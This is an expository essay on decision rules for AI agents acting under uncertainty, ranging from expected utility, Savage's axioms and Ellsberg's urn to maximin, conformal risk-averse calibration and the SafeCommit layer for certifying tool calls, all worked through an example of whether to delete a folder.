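One practical argument for maximizing expected utility is that it gives the same harm the same weight in every decision. Suppose an agent has two tasks, each of which could cause the same serious loss. In the first, it turns down a benefit of 5 units to avoid a 1 in 1,000 risk of the loss. In the second, it accepts a 1 in 100 risk for a benefit of 4 units. If it reversed both decisions, it would gain 5 units instead of 4 and cut the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. An agent that maximizes expected utility never misses such an improvement. An agent following rules that forbid some harms and ignore others can easily miss it.

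The statistician Leonard Savage made a more general argument in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Ten years earlier, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived utilities from an agent's preferences among gambles, but they took the probabilities as given. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that Savage's axioms produce probability and utility together, which also supports the use of subjective priors in Bayesian statistics. The philosopher Johanna Thoma notes that tables with actions as rows and states of the world as columns, like the folder table, have been standard since Savage.

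Savage begins with an agent's preferences among actions and asks what makes them coherent. Ellsberg goes through the main postulates in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961):

- P1: The agent can rank any two actions, or is indifferent between them, and its rankings are transitive. If it prefers moving to deleting and deleting to doing nothing, it prefers moving to doing nothing.
- P2: If two actions have the same payoff in some reading, the size of that payoff doesn't affect the choice between them.
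- P3: The agent rejects any action that another action dominates.
- P4: The reading on which the agent would rather stake a prize doesn't depend on how large the prize is.

Savage adds further, more technical postulates and proves that an agent whose preferences satisfy all the postulates chooses as if it assigned a probability to every reading and a utility to every outcome, then maximized expected utility.

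Much of the argument depends on P2. Suppose an agent can deliver a report by email or through a shared drive, and neither would work if the recipient's account is closed. It would be strange to choose email if a failed delivery means a loss of 10 units but the drive if it means a loss of 50, since the loss is the same for both methods. The choice should depend only on what happens if the account is open. This reasoning is usually called the sure-thing principle, and many writers use the name for P2 itself. According to *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023), Savage introduced the principle as an informal idea about dominance that motivates both P2 and P3.

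The theorem's axioms rule out incoherence between choices, but a coherent agent can still be badly informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that the probabilities derived from an agent's preferences need not be its actual beliefs. They also need not be accurate. An agent that gives R2 a probability of one in a million can satisfy every axiom and still regularly delete shared folders.

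### When the probabilities are unknown

The main objection to expected utility is that it needs probabilities the agent may not have. The 0.07 for R2 could come from an audit of thousands of similar folders, or a language model could have produced it when someone asked for a number. The calculation is the same in both cases, but many people feel that the decision should be different. Ellsberg devised a simple example in which acting on that feeling breaks Savage's rules.

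An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and each bet pays $100 or nothing.

| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often choose a bet on red over a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" over one on "red or yellow". In each pair they pick the bet with a known chance of winning, which is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow".

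No assignment of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black requires P(red) > P(black). Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which simplifies to P(black) > P(red). The two pairs of bets differ only in the yellow column, where both bets in each pair pay the same, so the choices also violate P2.

Ellsberg gave people time to reflect and showed them that their choices conflicted with the axioms. Some changed their minds, but others, including Savage, stood by their choices, so carelessness doesn't fully explain the pattern. Ellsberg was informally asking colleagues about imaginary bets. Laboratory experiments later found the same pattern to be common, but that doesn't settle whether an agent should choose this way.

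Ellsberg called the missing factor ambiguity, which depends on the amount, type and reliability of the information and on how well the sources agree. Ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful, if the sources conflict. Ellsberg observed that in ambiguous situations many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates. An agent with that attitude might guess that R2 has a 0.1% probability but act as if it were 1%, and so move the files even though deleting them would be the better choice at 0.1%.

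Defenders of Savage can answer with an argument that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave in 1961. Suppose a person chooses between two packages, and a fair coin is tossed before the draw. The first package gives the bet on red if the coin lands heads and the bet on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. The second gives the bet on black for heads and the bet on "red or yellow" for tails. Someone with the common preferences likes the first package's bet better whichever way the coin lands, and so should prefer that package. But whatever color is drawn, each package pays $100 with a probability of one half, so the person prefers one of two identical packages. Critics reply that the coin changes the problem, since it turns bets with unknown chances into a package with a known one, and a person who cares about ambiguity need not judge the package by judging its parts separately. Whether this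 is a reasonable exception to the sure-thing principle or a way of dodging it is still in dispute.

A simpler Bayesian reply is that the agent must choose, and any choice amounts to a bet on p. Deleting makes sense only if p is below 0.2%. An agent unsure of p can average over its uncertainty, because expected utility depends only on the mean of p. Suppose it is 95% confident that p is 0.05%, but allows a 5% chance that its information is poor and the true figure is 7%. That 5% doubt raises the mean to about 0.4%, which is above the threshold, so the agent moves the files instead of deleting them.

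The averaging in this reply helps only if the agent's doubts about its estimates are roughly accurate. When a well-calibrated agent gives events a 1% probability, they happen about 1% of the time. An overconfident agent might put R2 at 0.1% for folders of which 1% are shared. It would then delete them at an average loss of 0.1 units each, when moving them would have gained 7.87. An agent with the opposite error, which puts R2 at 1% when the true rate is 0.1%, moves the files and gives up about 1 unit per folder. Underestimating the danger therefore loses about eight times as much here as overestimating it by the same factor, and the expected-utility formula doesn't correct for this unless the agent already suspects its estimates are wrong.

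Smith describes a doctor, Harry, who can leave a patient's tremor untreated or prescribe one of two treatments. He knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Without treatment, the worst total is −30, which includes the loss of the use of a foot. With the treatments, it is −110 or −160, because the patient could lose the use of a hand. A reliable senior colleague tells Harry only that leaving the tremor untreated does not maximize expected value. Smith finds it credible that a conscientious doctor would still leave it untreated, knowing that this is the wrong choice by the standard of expected value.

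The argument copies the one from the drug case, where the doctor knowingly gives a drug that isn't the best. If that case refutes the view that one ought to do what is actually best, Harry's case should refute the view that one ought to maximize expected value. Smith takes the parallel as a sign that this form of argument can't establish any single account of obligation. Harry's caution may also give up a lot of value. Smith imagines that the colleague's figures put the more promising treatment at +7 and no treatment at −24, with only a 1% chance of losing the hand. Harry doesn't know this, and Smith accepts that keeping the worst possible loss small may be the best advice available to someone with so little information.

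## Judging an action by its worst plausible reading

Smith's doctor can keep the worst possible loss small without estimating a single probability. The statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory of decisions on this idea, which he set out in a book in 1950. His rule, maximin, values each action at its worst payoff over the plausible set W and picks the action for which that payoff is highest:

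a* = argmax over a of [ min over r in W of u(a, r) ]

Wald counted losses instead of payoffs, so statisticians often call the maximin rule minimax. In the folder example, the worst payoff is −1000 for deletion, −5 for the reversible move and 0 for doing nothing. An agent that follows maximin therefore leaves the folder alone.

The agent would leave the folder alone even if the move were worth 8 million units in R1 instead of 8, or if the move's loss in R2 were 0.01 instead of 5. Doing nothing has a payoff of zero in every reading, and any action with a possible loss, however small, has a worst case below zero. The result can change if doing nothing also causes a loss. Suppose the disk is nearly full and leaving the files in place loses 6 units in every reading. Doing nothing is then worth −6 at worst, compared with −5 for the move, so the agent moves the files.

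In 1951, while reviewing Wald's work, Savage described a rule that also counts missed benefits. The regret of an action in a reading is its shortfall from the best action available in that reading:

regret(a, r) = [ max over b of u(b, r) ] − u(a, r)

Minimax regret picks the action whose largest regret is smallest.

| | Regret in R1 | Regret in R2 | Regret in R3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
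| Delete the files | 0 | 1000 | 0 | 1000 |
| Move them reversibly | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

An agent that follows this rule moves the files, as it would if it maximized expected utility, but it gets there without any probabilities.

Regret has a drawback in that it depends on which other actions are available. Suppose the agent could also catalog the folder as a shared archive, which is worth +12 if the folder is shared and −10 if it is not. The best payoff in R2 rises from 0 to 12, so the largest regret becomes 17 for the move and 12 for doing nothing. Cataloging has a largest regret of 20. The agent now does nothing, although the payoffs of moving and doing nothing haven't changed and it doesn't choose the new option. This is a serious weakness of minimax regret for an agent whose tools change from week to week. Maximin avoids the problem because it values each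 action independently of the others.

### A worst case over probabilities

Maximin and minimax regret both discard whatever the agent knows about how likely the readings are. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that keeps part of this knowledge. Their agent has a set 𝒫 of probability distributions that it regards as possible. It works out each action's expected utility under every distribution in the set and judges the action by the lowest result:

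a* = argmax over a of [ min over P in 𝒫 of Σ P(r) · u(a, r) ]

This rule is called maxmin expected utility. Suppose the agent knows only that R2's probability p lies between 0.1% and 10%. Deletion and the move both lose value as p rises, so the worst case for both is p = 10%. Deletion is then worth −91 and the move 6.7, so the agent moves the files. It needs only an upper limit on p to make this choice. An agent that follows this rule can also make the common choices in Ellsberg's urn without inconsistency.

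The size of 𝒫 determines how cautious the agent is. If 𝒫 contains a single distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If it contains every distribution over W, the worst one puts all the probability on the worst reading, and the rule becomes Wald's. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) similarly obtains Wald's rule as the limit of a family of rules that give increasing weight to bad outcomes. A reading is plausible if at least one distribution in 𝒫 gives it a probability above zero.

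An agent can prepare for the worst case and still act boldly. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that receives forecasts with some guarantee of their quality. The agent considers every distribution compatible with the guarantee and prepares for the worst one. Without any guarantee, it follows maximin. If the forecasts are fully calibrated, it should act as though they were correct. Decision calibration, a much weaker guarantee, is enough to justify doing the same. It roughly requires forecasts to be right on average across the cases in which they lead to the same action.

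### Safety as an objective and as a constraint

The certification rule also looks at every plausible reading, so it is easy to confuse with maximin. Maximin makes the worst-case payoff the objective, the quantity the agent tries to raise as far as it can. The certification rule makes safety a constraint, and among the actions that pass, the agent is free to choose by reward:

maximize EU(a) subject to a ∈ Γ(r) for every r ∈ W

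In the folder example, moving the files and doing nothing both pass, and the agent moves the files because that has the higher expected utility. An agent that follows maximin does nothing, because moving the files could result in a loss of 5.

This difference largely determines whether the agent is useful. Almost everything an assistant does could cause some loss under some plausible reading. A message may interrupt someone, and a search may waste computing time. If doing nothing counts as zero, an agent that picks the action with the best worst case will decline nearly all such work. An agent under a constraint can accept small possible losses and still refuse large ones.

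The two rules also differ when every option is bad. Suppose a disk is failing, so doing nothing could lose 500 units and moving the files could lose 300. Maximin always selects an action, so the agent moves the files and accepts a possible loss of 300. No action passes the constraint, so an agent using that rule turns to its fallback.

The designer has to set the constraint's limit. If a loss above 4, instead of 10, counted as unsafe, the move would violate the constraint and the agent would do nothing, just as under maximin. The designer also has to assign a payoff to doing nothing. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, points out that a designer may give abstention a negative payoff, or the payoff of whatever the person or larger model that takes over does. The zero for doing nothing in the folder table is therefore an assumption about the task, and it affects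 maximin much more than it affects the constraint.

### What a set of readings can guarantee

So far the plausible set has been a given. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, ask when a set of readings is the right thing to give an agent, and what the agent should do with it. The agent sees an observation x, such as a directory listing or an X-ray. The true reading y is hidden, and the payoff u(a, y) depends on it and on the action. A predictor supplies a set C(x) of readings. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true reading, and the risk level α is the permitted probability that it does not:

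Pr[Y ∈ C(X)] ≥ 1 − α

This probability is an average over all the cases the agent meets. If α is 0.05, the set may be wrong in one case in twenty, and the guarantee does not cover any particular case.

The agent in this theory chooses the action with the highest value at risk, which is the largest payoff that an action reaches with probability at least 1 − α. In the folder example with α at 0.05, deletion has a value at risk of −1000, because its probability of reaching a payoff of 10 is 0.93, below the required 0.95. The move has −5 and doing nothing has 0, so the agent does nothing. With α at 0.10, the required probability falls to 0.90, and deletion's value at risk rises to 10. The move now has 8 and doing nothing still has 0, so the agent deletes the files.

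Computing value at risk for each observation requires probabilities that the agent seldom has. Kiyani and colleagues therefore work with an average version. A utility certificate is a function ν that states a payoff for each observation, and the agent's policy a must reach the stated payoff often enough:

Pr[u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)] ≥ 1 − α

A certificate of −1000 for every folder would always hold but would be useless, so the aim is to find the policy and certificate with the highest average stated payoff.

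Suppose all the agent knows about the true reading is the set C(x) and its coverage. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for α below 0.5, taking the maximin action within C(x) is minimax optimal, meaning no other policy has a better guarantee against the worst distribution compatible with the coverage. They first show that no policy can guarantee more than the maximin value for the least favorable observation. For any policy, one compatible distribution always produces that observation together with whichever reading in the set is worst for the policy's action. The set always contains the true reading under this distribution, but the agent gets only its action's worst payoff over the set. They then show that the maximin policy reaches this bound. Under every compatible distribution, the set contains the true reading with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it does, the agent receives at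 least the maximin value.

The condition on α excludes little of interest, since few people would use a set that misses the truth half the time. The theorem does not rule out other policies with an equally good guarantee, because the guarantee depends only on the least favorable observation.

A second theorem shows that this agent, given only a well-designed set, does as well by the standard of value at risk as one that knows all the probabilities. The proof starts from the best policy and certificate that full knowledge would allow. For each observation, the set consists of exactly those readings in which the policy's action reaches the stated payoff. It contains the true reading whenever the certificate holds, so its coverage is at least 1 − α. The maximin action over the set guarantees at least the stated payoff, because the original action reaches it in every reading in the set. (If no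 reading qualifies, Kiyani and colleagues add the one with the highest possible payoff.) Conversely, applying the maximin rule to any set with the required coverage gives a policy and a certificate. Simeone gives a short proof for a single observation and notes that an agent that maximizes expected utility, by contrast, needs the posterior distribution.

This construction is a concern for safety uses because the best set omits the readings in which the intended action does badly. With α at 0.10, the set for the folder consists of R1 and R3. It omits R2, which is more than twice as probable as R3, because R2 would rule out deletion. The certification rule's plausible set, by contrast, contains every reading the evidence has not excluded, including those that count against the intended action.

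### Risk-Averse Calibration

Kiyani and colleagues turn the theory into an algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC). It needs a model that assigns probabilities to readings, a collection of past cases with known answers, and a value for α. It has four steps:

1. For an observation x and a coverage level t, find the action with the highest payoff that it reaches with probability t according to the model. Call this payoff θ(x, t). The candidate set contains the readings in which the action reaches it.
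2. Choose t for each observation by maximizing θ(x, t) + βt, where β is a single number that applies to all observations. A larger β favors larger sets.
3. For each possible reading of the new case, provisionally treat it as the true one. Find the smallest β at which the candidate sets contain the answer in at least a share 1 − α of all the cases, past and new. Keep the reading if the new case's set contains it at that β.
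4. Take the maximin action over the readings that remain.

The third step is a form of conformal calibration, and it gives the required coverage even if the model's probabilities are wrong. A poor model only lowers the payoffs the agent can certify. The guarantee assumes that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. This assumption would fail for a company that has just reorganized its storage, since its old folders no longer resemble its new ones.

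The second step lets coverage vary between observations. The algorithm puts most of the permitted misses where they raise the certified payoff most, so coverage for some kinds of case can be well below 1 − α while average coverage is still correct.

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on a public collection of chest X-rays, with the following payoffs:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
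|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If all four conditions are plausible, additional testing has the best worst-case payoff, 4. Doing nothing is among the riskiest choices here, so maximin does not lead to inaction.

The main comparison was with an agent that calibrated the model's probabilities and then maximized expected utility. That agent had the highest average payoff, but it chose no action for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. RAC reduced this to under 10% at α = 0.02, and its average payoff was less than 5% lower. In a second test, which used movie ratings, the payoff was a movie's rating minus 3 if the agent recommended it and 0 if it didn't. At α = 0.05, RAC recommended low-rated movies (1 or 2) 75% less often than the expected-utility agent, and its average payoff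 was 15% lower. RAC also certified higher payoffs than three other ways of constructing the sets.

The 60% figure depends as much on the payoffs as on the use of expected utility. If only a normal lung and COVID-19 are possible, taking no action has the higher average payoff in the table until the probability of COVID-19 exceeds 6/14, or about 43%. A doctor who would never send such a patient home untreated must consider that mistake far worse than the table's payoffs imply. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, repeated the X-ray test with the losses from severe mistakes multiplied by ten, which lowers the threshold to about 6%. The experiment does show that RAC protects against some badly chosen payoffs, which is useful when the payoffs are guesses.

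### Averages that hide a dangerous action

RAC's guarantee is an average over all the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, including 40 deletions. With α at 0.05, up to 50 actions may fall short of their certificates, and all 40 deletions could be among them. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that applied papers sometimes misread average coverage as a statement about the individual case. It also warns that choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome may not be what a given user needs.

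Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, require the guarantee to hold separately for each action. The set must contain the true reading in at least 95% of the cases where the agent deletes something, and likewise for every other action. This is harder to achieve because the sets determine the actions, which in turn determine the cases each guarantee applies to. On the X-rays, with α at 0.05, their method was the only one tested that met the requirement for every action. It chose quarantine for 2.72% of the images, while the other methods never did. Its certified payoffs were slightly lower than RAC's, and the average set grew from 3.25 to 3.37 diagnoses.

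There are only four possible diagnoses, so sets of that size exclude very little. Under the payoffs in the table above, every set with three or four diagnoses leads to additional testing. The guarantee for each action therefore sacrifices little, partly because the agent was already very cautious.

X-rays also differ from agent tasks in that the doctor's decision doesn't change which condition the patient has. In the agent's case, whether colleagues lose their results depends on what it does to the folder. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the theory to this situation by giving each action its own set of possible outcomes. The agent then compares the worst outcome in each set and takes the action whose worst outcome is best.

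### Harsanyi's objection

Once R2 is in the plausible set, maximin gives the same answer whether R2's probability is 7% or one in a billion. The economist John Harsanyi objected to this in a review of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls had argued that people would use maximin to choose principles for their society if they did not know what position they would have in it.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, illustrates the problem with a choice between two jobs. Someone in New York is offered a dull, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying, and the plane might crash. Because the worst outcome of the Chicago offer is death, a person who follows maximin takes the New York job, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi concludes that maximin would lead to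 absurd decisions, and that people in the situation Rawls describes should maximize expected utility.

Rawls thought maximin was reasonable in particular situations, where probabilities are unreliable, gains above the guaranteed minimum matter little, and the alternatives could end in something intolerable. These conditions fit the safety constraint better than they fit maximin. They support refusing to delete the folder, since moving the files secures most of the benefit and deletion might destroy other people's work. They give much less support to doing nothing instead of moving the files, because a loss of 5 is hardly intolerable.

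The constraint answers only part of Harsanyi's objection. It stops small, remote losses from ruling out an action, but a large loss still rules it out at any probability. For example, a hospital's software might depend on the folder's current location and fail once the files move. If the plausible set includes that reading, even at a probability of one in a billion, the move is no longer certified. With enough imagination, someone could block nearly any action this way.

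### Where the set ends

Leaving remote readings out of the plausible set avoids the absurd cases, because a traveler can then disregard the plane crash and the agent can disregard the hospital. But the agent's choice now depends on where the set ends, and a tiny change in that boundary can have a large effect.

Suppose α is 0.05 and new evidence lowers R2's probability from 5.1% to 4.9%. The set may now omit R2, and the worst payoff from deletion within the set rises from −1000 to 10. An agent that follows maximin switches from doing nothing to deleting the files, even though deletion's expected payoff is still about 47 units lower than the move's. An agent that maximizes expected utility also has a threshold, at a probability of about 0.2%, but deletion and the move have equal expected payoffs there, so a slight error in the probability barely lowers the expected payoff.

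To agree with expected utility, the set of plausible readings would have to include R2 until its probability fell to 0.2%, or to 0.02% if the loss were 10,000 units. Which readings count as plausible therefore has to depend on the stakes as well as the evidence. Harsanyi could fairly say that anyone who weighs probability against loss this way is already calculating expected utility. A defender of the set can answer that someone does this calculation only once, when choosing the cutoff, and can leave a generous margin. The agent then only needs to know whether a reading's probability is above or below the cutoff. That is easier than estimating the exact probability, but it still takes a lot of data when the cutoff is as low as 0.2%.

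Another way to soften the edge is to give the omitted readings some weight. Wang and Dobriban consider every distribution that puts a probability of at least 1 − α on the set S, and judge an action by its expected loss under the worst of them. This is a form of maxmin expected utility, and it has a simple solution:

L(a) = ℓ_in(a) + α · max(ℓ_out(a) − ℓ_in(a), 0)

Here ℓ_in is the action's largest loss inside the set and ℓ_out is its largest loss outside. Maximin uses only the first term, and it chooses deletion when the set contains R1 and R3. With α = 0.10, this formula gives deletion a payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1000 = −91 and moving the files a payoff of 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 5 = 6.7. The agent therefore moves the files, although R2 is still outside the set.

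Wang and Dobriban's experiments show the same weakness in maximin. With the original X-ray losses, their method and RAC had similar worst-case results. With the tenfold losses, RAC's average loss rose sharply as α grew, while their method kept a stable average loss and almost never made the worst mistakes. In a simplified driving test built from road images, RAC's average loss began to rise once α passed about 0.03.

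*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) addresses the problem by replacing value at risk with the average loss over the worst α share of outcomes. For the folder at α = 0.10, that share consists of R2 (7%) and ordinary outcomes (3%). The average payoff over these outcomes is −697 for deletion, −1.1 for the move and 0 for doing nothing. The agent no longer deletes the files, though it narrowly prefers doing nothing to moving them.

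This average uses the actual probabilities of the bad readings, so a one-in-a-billion disaster has little influence unless its loss is enormous. But Wang and Dobriban's formula gives the full weight α to the worst reading outside the set, however remote it is. If the hospital reading counts as a possibility and would mean a loss of a million units, the move's value at α = 0.10 drops from 6.7 to about −100,000, and the agent does nothing. To use the formula, someone has to decide which readings are too remote to count even outside the set, and Harsanyi's objection applies to that decision too.

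## Certifying a tool call before it runs: SafeCommit

In an August 2026 preprint, Akewar and Ranjan describe SafeCommit, a software layer between an agent's reasoning and the tools that change things in the outside world. It uses past cases to help decide which readings are too remote to count. When the agent proposes an action, the layer builds a plausible set with a chosen coverage and applies the certification rule to it. If the action fails, the layer either runs a probe aimed at the readings that blocked it or falls back.

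### Proposing and scoring the readings

SafeCommit first turns the evidence into records with a fixed form. Each record states a proposition, such as "the folder is temporary", along with the entity it concerns, its source, its date, the status of the tool that returned it and its role in any policy. When a contradiction between records can't be settled, each way of resolving it becomes a candidate reading. SafeCommit then removes candidates that conflict with firm evidence or violate an explicit policy. For example, if a live check had just confirmed the recipient's address, this step would remove R3.

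Each remaining candidate gets a score for how badly it fits the evidence, which statisticians call a nonconformity score. SafeCommit's score combines the origin of the evidence, the agreement among its parts, the reading's agreement with current tool results and its compatibility with policy. The plausible set contains every candidate whose score is at or below a threshold κ:

W = { r : s(r) ≤ κ }

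A record from a trustworthy origin can still be out of date. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) calls a memory stale when the current version of its source record withdraws what the memory states. The memory's link to the original record remains correct. In the test built on this definition, a note comes from a record of day 31, which a newer record replaces on day 68. An agent deciding on day 79 sees the same note, with the same origin, as it would if nothing had changed, so it has to consult the current record to find the error.

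SafeCommit's score does not depend on which action the agent proposes, so its set never omits R2 just because R2 blocks deletion. The best sets of Kiyani and colleagues, which need not come from a threshold on any score, can omit R2 for that reason. SafeCommit may certify less profitable actions as a result.

### Split-conformal calibration

Developers set the threshold κ by split-conformal calibration, which needs past cases whose true reading is known, such as folders whose use an auditor later confirmed. They use one part of this data to design the score and a separate part for calibration. For each calibration case, they compute the score of the true reading only. These scores show how badly the true reading tends to fit the evidence.

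With n calibration cases and risk level α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score on the list, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 cases and α at 0.10, k is 20 × 0.90 = 18, so κ is the 18th smallest score.

The true reading of the new case also has a score, though the agent can't compute it because it doesn't know which reading is true. Adding this score to the 19 old ones makes 20. If the new case is of the same kind as the old ones and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The true reading is in the plausible set if its score is at or below the 18th smallest old score, which happens exactly when its rank is 18 or lower. The probability of this is 18/20, or 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives this proof for any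 number of cases.

Suppose the 18th smallest score is 0.62. In the new case R1 scores 0.15, R2 scores 0.41 and R3 scores 0.58. A fourth candidate, in which the path links to a system directory, scores 0.83. The agent keeps the first three and drops the fourth.

Like RAC, the rank argument requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, and so do cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes the odds for the next. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that exchangeable cases have exchangeable scores, provided nobody used the calibration cases to design the score. Akewar and Ranjan therefore require developers to fix the prompts, the score's weights, the probe costs and the maximum number of readings before using the calibration data.

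The argument does not require a good score. If the scores were random noise and α were 0.10, each candidate would stay in the set about 90% of the time regardless of the evidence. R2 would then block deletion for nine folders in ten, including plainly temporary ones. A bad score makes the agent less useful, but coverage is still 90%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls the score the most important choice in applying the method.

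The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new cases. A particular sample of 19 may contain unusually low scores, which makes the threshold too strict. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for this variation, which implies about a one-in-twelve chance that actual coverage is below 80% with 19 cases and α at 0.10. With 2,000 cases and α at 0.05, coverage is rarely more than a percentage point from 95%.

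The formula also fails when the sample is very small. With 50 cases and α at 0.01, the threshold would be the 51st smallest score, which doesn't exist. Angelopoulos and Bates then set the threshold to infinity, which keeps every candidate. SafeCommit uses the largest score instead, so the chance of missing the true reading can reach 1/51, about twice the permitted 1%. SafeCommit needs at least 99 cases to keep that chance within 1%.

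Labeled cases can easily be this scarce for the most sensitive actions. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used data from six language models to calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of argument in a tool call. Each split of the data had between 0 and 22 calibration examples of credentials, such as passwords. Their method pools the kinds of argument that are too rare to calibrate alone into one high-risk group.

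### The certificate and its bound

An action's blocking set contains the plausible readings in which the action is unsafe:

U(a) = { r ∈ W : a ∉ Γ(r) }

SafeCommit certifies the action only if U(a) is empty, which is the certification rule in another form. Let r* be the true reading. The bound on unsafe actions takes three steps:

1. If the agent takes action a, then a is safe in every reading in W.
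2. So if r* is in W, a is safe in r*. An unsafe action can therefore happen only when r* is not in W.
3. The probability of an unsafe action is at most the probability that r* is not in W, which is at most α.

The proof requires this coverage when the agent acts, which may be after several probes, but calibration provides it only for the initial set. A probe that always returns the truth removes only false readings, so a true reading that starts in W stays there as long as the world does not change in the meantime. An imperfect probe can remove the true reading, and the probability of this must be added to α. The bound also assumes that the true reading was among the candidates. If a proposal miss has probability β, the bound rises to α + β.

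The second step relies on the safety map. If the map wrongly marks deletion as safe in R2, the agent can delete a shared folder even though R2 is true and in the plausible set. Akewar and Ranjan therefore recommend building the map separately from the model that proposes actions. The map could use fixed policy checks, approval requirements, simulations of an action's effects or trained verifiers.

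This separation also helps trace failures. If the true reading was never a candidate, the proposal step failed. If it was a candidate but scored above the threshold, calibration failed. If it was in the set and the agent still did harm, the safety map was wrong. If the agent fell back even though the right readings were in the set and a suitable probe was available, it chose its probes badly.

Akewar and Ranjan also describe a softer certificate, which their experiments don't use. It allows an action if the total weight of its blocking readings doesn't exceed a small limit, which makes it a chance constraint. The weights would then affect safety directly, whereas under the strict rule they only help the agent choose a probe.

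### Merging readings with the same signature

The safety signature of a reading r is Γ(r), the set of actions that are safe in it. Two readings with the same signature have the same effect on certification. Suppose R2 is split into two readings, one in which the finance team uses the folder and one in which the research team does. In both, deletion is unsafe, but moving the files and sending the note are safe, so SafeCommit can merge the two readings and check only one.

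Merging doesn't change which actions pass. An action passes if it is safe in every reading, and each action is either safe in all of a merged group's readings or unsafe in all of them. With three proposed actions, merging reduces the 1,024 readings allowed by ten yes-or-no questions to at most 2³ = 8 groups, one for each signature.

This holds for a given plausible set and list of actions, and Akewar and Ranjan fix the list before certification. If the agent later considered copying the files to the finance team before deleting them, that new action would be safe in one half of R2 and unsafe in the other, so R2 would have to split.

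A probe can also make the agent drop a group of readings too early. Suppose the agent keeps only the finance reading as the representative of R2 and asks the finance team whether it uses the folder. If the team says no, the agent discards its only representative of R2 and deletion passes, although the research team may still have results there. The agent can avoid this error by keeping a list of each group's members and dropping the group only when it has ruled out all of them.

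### Commit, probe or fall back

SafeCommit's loop has four steps:

1. Build the plausible set and look up which actions are safe in each reading.
2. If the blocking set of a proposed action is empty, take the action.
3. If no action passes and the budget allows another probe, run the probe with the best score, drop the readings that its result contradicts, and return to step 2.
4. If no worthwhile probe remains, fall back.

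Suppose the agent has proposed only two actions, deleting the files and sending the note. R2 blocks deletion and R3 blocks sending, so the agent checks who owns the folder. If the folder is not shared, R1 and R3 remain and the agent may delete the files. It can then look up the recipient and, if the record is current, send the note. Akewar and Ranjan suggest certifying again after every action that changes something, because an earlier certificate may no longer apply.

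If the check shows that the folder is shared, only R2 remains. Deletion is still blocked, but sending now passes, because R3 was the only reading with an outdated recipient. This is a mistake, because the set left out the reading in which the folder is shared and the recipient is outdated. The omission made no difference while R2 and R3 were both in the set, but once the check removes R3, the agent can send a note that may go to the wrong recipient.

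A probe can also contradict every remaining reading. Every action then passes the test, because no reading is left in which it is unsafe. If no readings remain, either the true reading was missing from the set or a probe was wrong, so the agent should fall back.

### Scoring a probe

To choose a probe, SafeCommit estimates how much weight each probe will remove from the blocking readings and divides this by the probe's cost. The weights here can be the illustrative probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and each check can have a cost of 1.

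For deletion, the blocking weight is the 0.07 of R2. The folder check finds no sharing with probability 0.93, which removes R2 and its weight of 0.07. With probability 0.07 it finds that the folder is shared, and R2 stays. Its score is therefore

0.93 × 0.07 = 0.0651

For sending, the blocking weight is the 0.03 of R3, and the recipient lookup removes it with probability 0.97:

0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0291

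The folder check goes first. It would still go first if it cost twice as much as the lookup, but not if it cost three times as much.

These calculations keep the original weights after the probe. It may seem more natural to renormalize, so that the remaining weights add up to 1 again, as Bayes' rule requires. But the score then fails. If the folder is not shared, the probability of R2 drops from 0.07 to 0, and if it is shared, the probability rises to 1. The expected probability after the check is

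0.93 × 0 + 0.07 × 1 = 0.07

which is the same as before, so the expected reduction is zero. The same is true of any probe and any given action, because the average of the posterior probabilities always equals the prior. If an agent expected a check to make deletion look safer on average, it should already have raised its estimate of deletion's safety.

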